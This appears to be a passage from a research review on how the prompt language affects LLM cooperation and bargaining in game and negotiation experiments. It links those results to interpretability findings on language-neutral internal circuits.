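*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B, which also played in the FAIRGAME experiments with small models. The model had to give the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. Some of its neurons (the model's basic units of computation) carried information about the concept, and others about the prompt's language. The results replicate part of a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues.

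According to an overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a model's middle layers combine information into meanings that do not depend on any language, and its last layers turn those meanings into words of a particular language. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found less complete sharing between languages when it traced how models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The models often reused parts of the same circuitry, mostly for languages that mark this agreement in similar ways.

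If models also choose their moves in language-neutral layers, the prompt language should affect their messages more than their decisions. The FAIRGAME results do not fit this prediction well. The players only had to name an option, yet GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated far more in English than in Arabic. Differences in the templates might explain part of that gap, as might features that identify the language and influence the choice.

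Shared concepts would also make the influence of culture appear as a difference between models instead of between languages. If a model learns haggling from Punjabi text and stores it in features that it uses for every language, it will haggle in English too, and a comparison of languages would miss that influence.

Tasks involving opposites and verb endings are very different from bargaining, so these predictions are tentative. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that findings about internal pathways do not establish how assigning a model a reasoning language affects cost and accuracy. The same limitation applies to strategic play.

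Interpretability methods could help test the prior. According to the overview, researchers can force a model to answer in another language, whatever the language of the prompt, by changing features in its late layers. An experimenter could do this during an ultimatum game while leaving the English prompt unchanged. If offers changed, the cause could not be a translation or an instruction naming the language.

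### Models released in 2026

Language effects still appear in newer models. Huynh and colleagues found them in models from 2026, as did Eom and Khandwekar. Neither team compared the same model with reasoning on and off, so their results can't show whether reasoning made the effects larger or smaller.

Qwen3 235B had the smallest language gap of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested. The gap may be small because the model reasons in English whatever the prompt language, as the Qwen models did in the games of Hakimov and colleagues, but nobody has checked this. Another Qwen model, Qwen3.7 Flash, switched entirely to English in 12 of Eom and Khandwekar's Korean negotiations.

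Language may also affect tone and decisions separately. Another language model labeled the sellers' rejections and counteroffers as softened more often in the Korean negotiations than in the English ones (11.7% compared with 3.6%). Eom and Khandwekar do not claim that this politeness caused the sellers' larger concessions.

No published game experiment appears to have compared models released in 2026 with reasoning on and off in several languages. Hakimov and colleagues come closest, but they used models from 2025 and three well-resourced European languages. The mathematics results suggest that an experiment with Punjabi or Swahili would show larger differences.

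*Translating the Translator* (2026) describes how popular frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen, often fix the prompts and the messages between agents in English, even when the user writes in Hindi or Arabic. Two agents built this way may negotiate entirely in English on behalf of people who speak neither English nor each other's language. The user's language could then affect the outcome only through the translation of the original request.
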